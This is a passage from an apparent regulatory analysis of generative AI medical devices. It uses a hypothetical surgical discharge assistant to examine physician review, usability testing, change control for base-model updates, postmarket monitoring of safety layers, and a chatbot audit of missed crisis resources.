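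### Physician sign-off in guardrailed AMIE

Google researchers tested a stricter form of human review in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system, g-AMIE, is a guardrailed version of AMIE, an experimental system that conducts diagnostic conversations. g-AMIE may question a patient but may not give individual medical advice. It drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient, which a primary care physician then reviews in an interface called the "clinician cockpit". The patient receives a diagnosis or plan only after the physician authorises it.

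The study used patient actors and 60 scenarios to compare g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same ban on individual advice. Supervising physicians reviewed the work of every group. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans, and the decisions made after review were also better. The researchers caution that the clinicians were not used to working this way, which probably led the study to understate their abilities.

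The study evaluated the final, approved consultation, which is what matters to the patient, so it measured the physician and the software as a team. But high quality in the approved consultations doesn't show how often the physician would stop a dangerous proposal, because good drafts contain few errors to catch. A test of the review itself would include drafts with known errors.

The discharge assistant could use the same design, asking questions about the calf and leaving the answer to a clinician. That would greatly reduce the risk of false reassurance from the model, but it would bring back the overnight wait that led the company to reject a similar design in its risk file.

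### Usability testing of critical tasks

Usability testing examines whether people can use a device without dangerous mistakes. Manufacturers usually follow the international standard IEC 62366-1. FDA's guidance on human factors, which isn't binding, focuses on "critical tasks", meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. The discharge assistant has critical tasks for two groups of users:

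- A patient has to notice urgent advice, understand it and know whom to call.
- A nurse has to open an alert in time, read the patient's own words as well as the software's summary, and reject an unsafe draft.

The company first tests early designs and fixes the problems it finds. It then validates the final version in realistic conditions with people who resemble the real users. For the nurse, that might mean a full queue, a ringing telephone and the training she would normally receive. Observers record errors and near misses without helping, and afterwards ask participants what went wrong. If a nurse overlooked an alert because it had the same colour as routine messages, the company should change the colour before considering more training, because design changes come before information in the order of risk controls.

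FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each main group of users. A problem that affects one nurse in ten has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of appearing among 15 nurses, so a group of that size will usually reveal common design faults. It is much too small to show that nurses rarely miss unsafe drafts. If each of the 15 nurses saw one unsafe draft and all of them rejected it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

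The proportion of unsafe drafts in the test also matters. A nurse who finds an error in every second draft will soon read them all suspiciously, whereas at work she might approve a hundred good drafts before seeing a bad one. To show a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the company would need 29 nurses to review one unsafe draft each, and all 29 would have to reject theirs. If each unsafe draft were hidden among 99 good ones and a nurse spent a minute on every draft, the test would take each nurse an hour and 40 minutes.

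## Change control when the model, the prompt or the layer is updated

Bench tests and clinical studies apply to the software versions the manufacturer tested. If the manufacturer later rewrites the discharge assistant's prompt, or the vendor alters the base model, those results may no longer hold. Change control is the set of procedures a manufacturer uses to decide which changes to allow, what to retest, and whether a regulator has to agree first.

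### What can change and how the manufacturer learns of it

A generative device has many parts that can change, and the manufacturer controls only some of them. Crowell & Moring list the model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, user interface and orchestration logic, which is the code that determines which component runs next.

| Change to the discharge assistant | Who starts it | How the company learns of it |
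|---|---|---|
| A new base model replaces the old one | The vendor | Notice under the contract, or a public announcement |
| An unannounced adjustment to the hosted model | The vendor | Its own repeated tests, or complaints |
| The system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every message | The company's engineers | Its own records |
| The threshold at which the symptom checker escalates | The company, perhaps after nurses complain of false alarms | Its own records, unless hospitals can adjust the setting |
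| A clinical rule, such as the daily paracetamol limit | The company's pharmacist, after clinical guidance changes | By following the guidance |
| The reference library of approved leaflets | The hospital | An import log, if the software keeps one |

Unannounced changes are the hardest to detect. In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether running a fixed performance test every night would be enough to detect a cloud vendor changing its model without notice. Hall Render notes that third-party models can influence refusal behaviour, content policies and output formatting. A nightly test would catch some changes quickly. Suppose the company sends 1,000 harmless questions each night and the model normally declines 40. If the vendor tightens its content policy and refusals rise to 80, the company will see the increase the next morning.

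An increase in dangerous replies is much harder to detect. In the risk file's example, the finished device gives an unsafe reply to 0.5% of emergencies. A nightly run of 300 emergencies would produce one or two such replies, or about three if the rate doubled. The company would have to pool the results of many nights to tell that increase from chance, while patients kept using the assistant.

### When a change needs a new submission in the US

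A device cleared through 510(k) needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use, according to the summary of FDA's regulations in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, which need a supplementary application for any change affecting safety or effectiveness unless an exception applies. The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a submission and records its reasons, but FDA may later disagree.

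FDA's separate guidance on software changes makes this test stricter for safety layers than for most other code. Under that guidance, which isn't binding, a change probably needs a new 510(k) if it adds or alters a control for a hazard that could cause significant harm. Raising the symptom checker's threshold to reduce the nurse's false alarms would probably need one, because it alters the control for a potentially fatal hazard. Repairing a fault so that the checker again meets its cleared specification probably wouldn't. Replacing the base model would almost certainly need a new 510(k), because it could affect every reply.

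Prompt changes are the hardest to classify. A seemingly cosmetic instruction to write shorter replies might cause the model to leave out the sentence about breathlessness. The company therefore has to test a prompt change before judging whether it is significant. If the company concludes that no submission is necessary, it still has to document the change in its quality system.

### What a predetermined change control plan contains

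Section 515C of the US device statute, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer make a significant change without a new submission if the change follows a plan that FDA has authorised. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them. Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may also set performance requirements and require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

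FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, is the current final guidance for AI-enabled devices. It keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 version. The middle column summarises the details of that earlier version.

| Part of the plan | What FDA recommends | Possible entry for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific, testable changes, with their expected frequency and whether they apply at every site | Replace the base model with a later version from the same vendor, at most twice a year, at every hospital |
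| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | Run stored messages through the old and new versions, and release the new one only if its error rates stay within set margins |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together | A new model may write more clearly but fail on different messages, and a new prompt may affect it differently |

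*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August guidance also covers labelling duties and the modifications that still require a new submission. The December 2024 version gives hypothetical examples of such modifications. In one, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms. Its plan permits this if sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that counts as acceptable. The retrained alarm also turns out to predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to add that claim. In another, a skin-lesion tool for professionals can't become a patient-facing product under its existing plan. Likewise, the discharge assistant's company couldn't use a plan for the nurse's drafting tool to start sending replies directly to patients.

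Retraining the symptom checker would fit the alarm example closely. Replacing a bought-in base model fits less well, because much of the guidance concerns manufacturers that retrain their own models. The closest precedent is the skin-lesion example, whose plan allows any smartphone with a camera that meets minimum specifications. The company could write minimum specifications for a base model too. However, a camera's specifications are a fair guide to image quality, while no specification sheet shows whether a language model will wrongly reassure a patient with a clot, so the plan would have to rely almost entirely on the tests in its protocol. Using a language model does not rule out such a plan, since FDA has authorised one for UpDoc's narrower product.

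A plan also requires the company to record the result and leave the change out if the new version fails a test and the company can't resolve the failure. Releasing the version anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal categories that make it unlawful to sell, and FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

Parts of the assistant that contain no AI, such as the dose rules, fit more naturally under FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). That guidance covers devices generally, but FDA lists it as a draft that is not for implementation. *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance* (McCarty, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, disputed FDA's reading of the statute and called the AI guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority". AdvaMed made the complaint in April 2025, four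 months before FDA issued the current version of the AI guidance.

### Significant changes in the EU

EU device law has no equivalent of the US plan. Under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must approve a change to a class III device if the change could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the quality system and examines technical documentation for a sample of products. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about plans for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers, and their contract sets out which other changes the manufacturer must report. The discharge assistant's class, which is uncertain, therefore affects how its updates are reviewed as well as its first assessment.

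The phrase "significant change" has a narrower legal use in Europe. Devices certified under the EU's older directives may stay on sale for a transitional period only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. MDCG 2020-3, a guidance document, explains this rule and counts a changed algorithm as significant. The guidance doesn't govern a new product such as the discharge assistant, which gets no transitional period. A notified body would probably still consider a new base model a significant change.

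The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise medical device law would let manufacturers and their notified bodies agree on plans for future changes. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, a manufacturer can discuss such a plan with its notified body but has no statutory right to skip a later review.

The AI Act does provide for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) adds that changes are not substantial modifications if they were determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The discharge assistant does not learn from its patients, so the company would rely on the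 general definition. It could argue that replacing the base model is not a substantial modification because the first assessment covered both the replacement and the tests for it.

On either timetable given earlier, these provisions do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices as such, although the Act's separate entry for emergency triage had an earlier date. Even once they apply, planning a change under the AI Act will not remove the duty to report it under device law.

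### Why a checker tuned on one model needs retesting on another

Suppose a new base model answers 300 of 10,000 emergencies unsafely, down from 500 with the old model. The unchanged symptom checker reads the patient's message before the model does, so it still misses 1,000 of the emergencies. With the old model, 50 unsafe replies got past the checker. If the new model fails only on messages that the old model also got wrong, no more than those 50 can get past.

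But the new model may fail on different messages, which could make the product more dangerous even though the model is better. If the checker misses 30% of these failures, 90 unsafe replies reach patients, and the risk file's estimate rises from 10 harms per million conversations to 18.

A layer that reads the model's output depends on the model even more directly. Engineers may have tuned an output checker on drafts containing the phrase "this is normal", while the new model writes "many people notice this after surgery". The old model may have written the paracetamol limit as "4 g a day", while the new one writes "two tablets up to four times a day". The dose rule is unchanged, but the software that extracts the dose now needs the tablet strength.

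In the bench tests described earlier, the same layer worked much better with some models than with others. But the next version of a vendor's model may behave more like its predecessor than an unrelated model would.

The Duke group's retraining of Llama 8B more closely resembles an update, because the researchers started with the same model. The layer still worked, but the retrained model broke the required format more often. An update can therefore disrupt the interface between a model and its layer even when the model's clinical reasoning stays intact.

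A company also has to know how much replies vary from day to day when nobody has changed anything, as they did in Xiao and colleagues' repeated tests. If 10% of answers differed after an update, the cause could be the update or ordinary variation, so the company needs repeated runs of the old version for comparison.

### Replacing a retired base model

Suppose the vendor announces on 1 March that it will retire the discharge assistant's base model on 1 September. The company has an authorised plan that covers the replacement. Its contract includes version pinning, so the vendor must keep serving the exact version the company named until the retirement date. A notice clause guarantees six months' warning and access to the new version during that time. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate both terms early, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative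 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) advises them to check that they can monitor the model's performance.

| Month | What the company does | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| March | Runs every test message through the current device several times and stores the replies | Gaps in the stored results |
| April | Adjusts the prompt and layers to the new model, using messages kept apart from the test set | The model cannot reliably follow the required format |
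| May | Repeats the premarket tests on the finished device | The miss rate or false alarm rate falls outside its margin |
| June | Runs the new version on live messages with its replies hidden | Clinicians find a new kind of dangerous error |
| July | Releases it at one hospital | Alerts, refusals or delays rise sharply |
| August | Releases it at the other hospitals, with the old version on standby | A serious incident |
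| September | Loses access to the old model | Nothing, because the company can no longer go back |

The stored replies matter because FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original version and the latest one. A comparison with the latest version alone could hide a gradual decline. If three successive replacements each raised the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points, each could pass under a 0.5-point margin, but the final miss rate would be 1.2 points higher than that of the device FDA reviewed. Nobody can query the retired model after September, so before then the company has to collect the old device's answers to every message it might need later, including some messages its engineers have never seen.

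For this comparison, the miss rate is the share of emergencies that receive an unsafe reply with every layer switched on. Suppose the company has set a margin of 0.5 percentage points and has 2,000 stored emergencies. The old device answered 10 of them unsafely and the new one 12. The new device corrected six of the old failures and introduced eight others. Because both versions answered the same messages, the uncertainty depends on the 14 messages where their results differ:

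increase = (8 − 6) ÷ 2,000 = 0.001, or 0.10 percentage points

upper limit ≈ 0.001 + 1.96 × √14 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.0047, or 0.47 percentage points

The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is just below 0.5 points, so the update passes. With 500 emergencies and the same proportions, the limit would be about 0.83 points and the update would fail.

The size of the margin also needs a clinical justification. A margin of 0.5 points would allow 50 more unsafe replies among the 10,000 emergencies in a million conversations. By the risk file's figures, those replies would harm 10 more patients and double the residual risk, so a reviewer could reasonably refuse the margin. But a margin of 0.1 points would require roughly 27,000 stored emergencies, even if the test found no difference between the versions. Few companies could collect that many, which is another reason to screen for the most dangerous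 symptoms with tick-box questions and a fixed rule that do not involve the base model.

The false alarm rate needs its own margin, because the company could otherwise keep the miss rate down by escalating far more messages. If the July release raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%, a hospital with 10,000 conversations a month would see about 200 extra alerts. About 100 of the month's conversations would be emergencies, and the old device would have answered fewer than one of them unsafely on average. A month without incidents at one hospital is therefore very weak evidence about the miss rate.

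FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rollback, the return to an earlier version, among their update procedures. For a hosted model, rollback works only while the vendor keeps the old version running. After that, the company needs another fallback, such as a restricted mode that shows approved leaflets word for word and sends every symptom question to a nurse. It should test this mode and include it in the original submission. If the new model failed in May and the company could not fix the problem, a new submission might take longer than the three months left, and the restricted mode might be the only version the company could lawfully run in September.

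### Who is responsible for a vendor's change

FDA has not settled how to treat changes that a model vendor initiates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options in the discussion paper, which range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one possible option between the two. The agency also wants advice on how manufacturers should detect and respond to vendors' updates. Covington mentions contractual arrangements and technical controls for this purpose.

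RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers, responding to an earlier FDA request for comment, said existing quality-system controls were sufficient for monitoring. ISO 13485, now part of US regulation, gives them a good argument. Where applicable, it requires a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its product meets the agreed requirements. A pinned model supplied under a contract with a notice clause fits this requirement well.

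The argument is weaker for a vendor that won't agree to give notice, and a small device company may have little power to insist. Lenz points out that the quality regulation ties verification after release to design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete change. A manufacturer that isn't told about an adjustment has nothing to prompt it to verify the device again, so Lenz suggests the regulation may need updating.

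Model developers' position is harder to establish. In a comment to FDA based on feedback from foundation model providers, device makers and health systems, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for regulatory expectations that rise gradually with risk and take account of mitigations, validation and postmarket controls. That approach would count against requiring authorisation for every vendor update. But the Chamber represents both vendors and their customers, so its comment is poor evidence of what either group would accept from the other.

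Provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices. On that view, a nurse should not have to work out from odd replies that the base model has changed. But the principle doesn't cover every update, because the hospital controls the reference library. If the hospital uploads a leaflet with the wrong blood-thinner dose, the company may have no way of knowing.

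The device manufacturer is the natural party to make responsible for testing, because only it has both the finished device and its acceptance criteria. To test an update, it needs advance notice and a period of access to both the old and new versions of the model. FDA could therefore reasonably expect manufacturers of high-risk devices to use only models whose vendors guarantee this notice and access, or models they run on their own servers. That would exclude some vendors, but it would not require FDA to regulate every update to a general-purpose model.

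### Can the model change freely beneath a stable layer?

Sellers of safety layers have a commercial reason to present them as independent of the base model. If a fixed layer guaranteed safety, a manufacturer could adopt each new model immediately and avoid most retesting. The Duke results give some support to the claim of independence, because rule violations were rare with every model once the layer and handoff were on.

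The same results also show a drawback of relying on the layer. A company that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen 2.5 7B would withhold 485 replies per 1,000 instead of 15, with hardly any change in the violation rate. Its nurses would have to answer the messages whose replies were withheld, which would make the service unworkable even though the layer remained stable.

A layer also passes on any error it doesn't check for, as the Duke layer did with the replies that a physician later rated potentially harmful. A new model could make such errors more or less common without changing the layer's own figures. This is a practical reason for FDA to examine the finished device instead of its separate parts.

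The claim is more convincing when the layer fully determines what reaches the patient. If a fixed rule sends everyone who ticks "swelling in one calf" to a nurse before the model is involved, no change to the model can affect that step. The company would only need to confirm that the new version has not altered the route around that step. If the model chooses among 40 answers written by nurses, a new model can't invent advice, but it can choose the wrong answer, so the company still has to test its choices. If the model writes its own replies, as the discharge assistant's does, a new model requires the full set of tests even when the layer's code is unchanged.

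## Postmarket surveillance of the layer and the device

Before sale, the manufacturer can test the discharge assistant on perhaps a few thousand emergencies. If hospitals then use it for 100,000 conversations a month and 1% involve an emergency, patients will describe another thousand emergencies to it every month in their own words. Some replies will be wrong in ways the manufacturer did not anticipate in testing. Postmarket surveillance is how the manufacturer finds those replies and the regulator learns of the dangerous ones.

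### Reporting duties in force

US law mostly requires manufacturers to react to events. Under Part 803 of FDA's regulations, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report malfunctions. ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to collect feedback after sale, but it does not prescribe a method.

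EU law also requires manufacturers to look for problems. Each must have a surveillance plan for gathering data actively and systematically, and most must write periodic safety reports. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

Great Britain introduced similar duties on 16 June 2025. They cover both UKCA-marked and CE-marked devices, so a company that relies on European certification still has to report British incidents to the MHRA.

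| Duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a death | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Report a serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated | As in the EU |
| Report the most urgent cases | 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm to the public | 2 days, for a serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Report an event without harm | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | An incident that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health | As in the EU |
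| Write periodic reports | No general duty for 510(k) devices | Yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa | Similar reports |

### Errors that the layer catches, a nurse catches or nobody notices

Suppose the model drafts a reply that recommends 6 g of paracetamol a day, and the dose rule withholds it. The finished device has worked as specified, so the company has no malfunction to report in the US. It probably has no incident to report in Europe either, because the patient never saw the reply.

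Suppose the assistant tells the patient with the swollen calf to rest, and a nurse who opens the conversation for another reason sees the reply and rings her in time. In the EU and Britain this is probably a serious incident, because the reply might have led to a death. In the US, whether it must be reported depends on whether it counts as a malfunction, which the regulation defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A device that tells a patient with a possible clot to stay at home has hardly performed as intended, so the company would have a weak argument if it said that one miss is within specification because its checker only has to catch 98% of clot messages. But FDA has not settled how a specification written as a rate applies to a single reply.

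If the nurse has to approve every reply, her rejection of a bad draft is a risk control that worked, as the dose rule did. If she found the reply by chance, the controls had already failed.

A reply that nobody notices won't be reported. The patient may go to another hospital, where the doctors have never heard of the assistant. Every deadline in the table starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so a company that looks less carefully has fewer reports to file.

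### How well existing reports capture AI failures

Two studies found that FDA's database of incident reports contains little information about AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

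Both studies used data from before FDA cleared UpDoc's conversational product, and reports about language models could well be worse. An engineer can examine a cracked pump, but a falsely reassuring reply looks like any other, and a patient who believed it has no reason to complain. The American Hospital Association (AHA) seems to recognise the problem. AHA (2025) lists bias, hallucinations and model drift as challenges that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for, and MedTech Dive reports that the AHA wants FDA to update adverse event reporting.

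### Caught errors as data

Errors that a layer catches rarely appear in incident reports, but they are the most plentiful evidence the company has. Collecting them takes planning, because the symptom checker diverts a message before the model sees it. The log records the escalation but not what the model would have answered. The company could have the model draft a reply anyway and store it where no patient will see it.

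The table applies the risk file's invented rates to a month of 100,000 conversations. In the third column, the model gives twice as many unsafe answers. In the fourth, the checker misses half of the emergencies that the model answers unsafely.

| Per month | As in the risk file | Worse model | Worse checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts that the checker stops | 45 | 90 | 25 |
| Unsafe replies that reach patients | 5 | 10 | 25 |
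| Patients harmed | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A rise from 45 to 90 stopped drafts would be obvious within a month, while a rise from one harmed patient to two could easily be chance. Stopped drafts can therefore reveal a change in the base model long before injuries do. But if the checker itself gets worse, the number of stopped drafts could fall from 45 to 25, which looks like an improvement, while five times as many unsafe replies reach patients, so the company also has to examine the replies the checker let through.

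### A monitoring scheme for the discharge assistant

According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating the premarket benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review real inputs and outputs, and checking for drift. For the discharge assistant, such a scheme might track the following measures. The expected values assume the same invented rates of 10% for misses across all emergencies and 5% for false alarms.

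| Measure | Expected value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate: share of messages the checker escalates | 5.9% | A rise suggests more false alarms or sicker patients; a fall may mean missed emergencies |
| Override rate: share of escalations the nurse marks as needless | 85% | A rise wastes her time; a fall may mean that she has stopped questioning the checker |
| Handoff time: from escalation to the nurse's answer | Within 15 minutes for 95% of cases | Delays that harm patients whom the checker correctly identified |
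| Clinician review of a random sample of blocked or escalated messages | Mostly harmless questions | Refusals that leave patients without needed advice |
| Clinician review of a random sample of released replies | Almost no unsafe replies | Errors that no layer detects |
| Later hospital visits for clots or infections | Set from the hospital's past records | Emergencies that the assistant may have missed |

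Reviewing released replies is the only measure here that lets clinicians look directly for the errors that matter most, but it is also the least productive. A month's 94,150 released conversations would contain about 100 missed emergencies and five unsafe replies to them. If clinicians read a random 600 conversations each month, they would find such a reply about once every 31 months.

The company can improve its odds of finding unsafe replies by choosing which conversations clinicians read. Suppose a second screen, with a very low threshold for flagging, picks out 5,000 of the released conversations, including four of the five with unsafe replies. At a minute each, clinicians would need about 83 hours a month to read them all. They should also keep reading a smaller random sample to find unsafe replies that the second screen doesn't flag.

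How thoroughly a company looks for unsafe replies determines how well a suspension threshold can detect an increase in them. If reviewers find an average of four a month, the company might suspend the assistant when they find nine or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the true rate tripled, they would find at least nine in about 85% of months. A company that relied on complaints might find an average of only one a month. With about the same chance of a false alarm, its threshold would be four, which it would reach in only 35% of months if the true rate tripled.

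Other triggers for suspension don't need statistics. The assistant could switch automatically to the restricted mode described under change control if the checker stopped responding, if no nurse had signed in, or if the vendor's model version was unexpected. A death that might be connected with a reply should also trigger restricted mode until the company has investigated it. In the US, switching to this mode may count as a correction that the manufacturer has to report within 10 working days.

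FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. Such agents could read all 94,150 conversations. But a supervising model may miss the same messages as the checker, so clinicians would still have to measure what it misses.

### Slingshot AI's audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, has published an audit of this kind. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and outsiders can't check the transcripts because they are private.

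Ash has two safeguards. Slingshot trained the conversational model to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, such as the US 988 helpline. A separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the model's replies, and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk of suicide.

The researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag was enough to send a conversation for review. That produced more false alarms than the reviewers could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

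| Stage | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk among the rest | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model gave crisis resources in confirmed cases | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations that involved risk, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. In one conversation, a user explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and later used only the code. The classifier did not flag the messages, but the model interpreted the code correctly and offered help. The three conversations in which the model failed to give crisis resources all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of these, the model persuaded the user to contact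 another person but gave no helpline.

Here the model made up for the classifier's misses, which reverses the usual argument for a safety layer. This is good evidence for using two safeguards that work differently, but it also means that replacing the model could remove most of the protection in those 80 cases even if the classifier stayed the same. Unlike Slingshot, the discharge assistant's company does not control its model.

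The classifier's own miss rate is harder to establish because Stamatis and colleagues did not have psychologists review the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. If all 456 really involved risk, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15%. If some were false alarms, its miss rate among the conversations that the judge flagged was higher.

The published failure rate of 0.38% is the three failures divided by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which psychologists had found no risk. The model failed in three of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, which is 3.75%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 11%. A risk file needs this second rate for the model, because it measures how often the second safeguard fails when the first already has.

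These figures still depend on the judge, which could have missed some conversations. The researchers therefore had clinicians review a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the judge's or classifier's results. Six involved risk, and the model gave crisis resources in all six. The same sample supports two very different upper limits.

| What the rate describes | Failures found | Highest plausible rate |
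|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Conversations involving risk | 0 of 6 | 46% |

The second limit comes from asking how high the miss rate *m* could be if six cases in a row had gone well, with 2.5% as the limit for luck:

(1 − *m*)⁶ = 0.025, so *m* ≈ 0.46

Stamatis and colleagues report that the sensitivity of their judge, which also caught all six, could be anywhere from 54.1% to 100%. The less strict, one-sided method behind the 0.5% figure would allow a miss rate of up to 39%, which is hardly more reassuring.

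A regulator would ask for the second limit because a safeguard can fail only in conversations that involve risk. Suppose 0.4% of a product's conversations involved risk and it never offered anyone crisis resources. It would fail in only 0.4% of all conversations, which is below 0.5%, even though it failed every person who needed help. The rate across all conversations is still useful for estimating the total number of failures, but even by that measure 0.5% would allow 5,000 per million conversations.

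Clinicians would have to read far more conversations to narrow the second limit. By the sample-size method used for bench tests, showing a miss rate below 5% would take 59 at-risk conversations with no misses. If at-risk conversations are as common as in Slingshot's sample, clinicians would have to read about 5,900 random conversations to find that many.

The researchers also estimate that between 3 and 5.5 of the 20,000 users received no crisis resources when they should have. The estimate allows for conversations the judge may have missed, but assumes that the model did as well in those as in the ones the judge caught. If the judge missed the subtlest messages, the model may have missed them too. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share data for research, and it measured whether the product offered help but not whether anyone used it.

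### Monitoring in exchange for less evidence before sale

FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper and argues strongly for it. A premarket study measures one version of a device in one population, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Paying for premarket studies can also bankrupt a company before it has any income. Innolitics sells testing systems and would benefit from the change, but the gap between scripted and real messages in the Medicaid study supports part of its argument.

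In a passage that Eglovitch quotes, FDA concedes that the usual testing may be impractical for these devices. Hospitals made a similar case in late 2025, in response to an earlier FDA request for comment. According to 24x7, the AHA suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance while maintaining safety.

The October 2026 comments address the conditions for such a trade. Pennic reports that ATA Action, the telehealth lobby, wants PCCPs and joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies can try products under supervision and relaxed rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for requirements scaled to risk and asks that assessments count the harm from sending people to hospital needlessly as well as from failing to send them. Monitoring can measure needless referrals quickly because they are common.

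One objection to accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for postmarket surveillance is that there may be little premarket evidence left to give up. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study in which only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had been evaluated for patient outcomes.

FDA also has a mixed record on accepting postmarket data in place of premarket evidence. A Federal Register (2019) notice announced FDA guidance on accepting greater uncertainty, with examples limited to premarket approval of breakthrough devices and devices for small groups of patients. CSPI, a US consumer group, had urged FDA to withdraw the draft or restrict it to breakthrough devices, arguing that it could lower standards that were already too low. Lenz finds that FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept postmarket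 data instead of premarket evidence, and thinks the new postmarket ideas may require new legal authority.

That legal question is more pressing because FDA's power to require studies after sale depends on a device's route to market. With premarket approval, FDA can make such a study a condition of approval, and National Law Review notes that a manufacturer may have to withdraw the device if the results are bad. Most AI devices go through 510(k) instead, where FDA has less power to attach such conditions. It can require surveillance of some devices through special controls or by order, but it would need a firmer legal basis to accept postmarket evidence in place of premarket evidence generally.

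Based on the risk file, FDA could reasonably accept more premarket uncertainty about over-refusal, workload and usability while still requiring strong premarket evidence about fatal errors. A day's traffic is enough to measure the discharge assistant's false alarm rate, and an error in the premarket estimate mostly wastes nurses' time. Underestimating missed clots would harm patients. If the company expected its checker to miss 10% of unsafe replies but it actually missed 50%, 30 patients would be harmed over six months instead of six, and the company would have to detect the difference from a handful of cases a month.

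### FDA's pilot for devices without authorisation

FDA is already testing a limited version of this trade. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which covers digital health devices generally, a manufacturer can offer a device to some patients before authorisation. The manufacturer must do so through ACCESS, a payment model run by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. It can take part in ACCESS itself or supply the device to organisations that do. FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which can include premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices. The manufacturer still needs authorisation to offer the device for that use outside ACCESS.

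To qualify, the device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for certain chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression or anxiety. It must not present a potential for serious risk. FDA may ask candidates for data showing that the device is adequately safe, a plan for monitoring its performance, and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects them to use the results when they eventually apply for authorisation. The discharge assistant would not qualify, because recovery after surgery is not on the list and a missed clot can be fatal.

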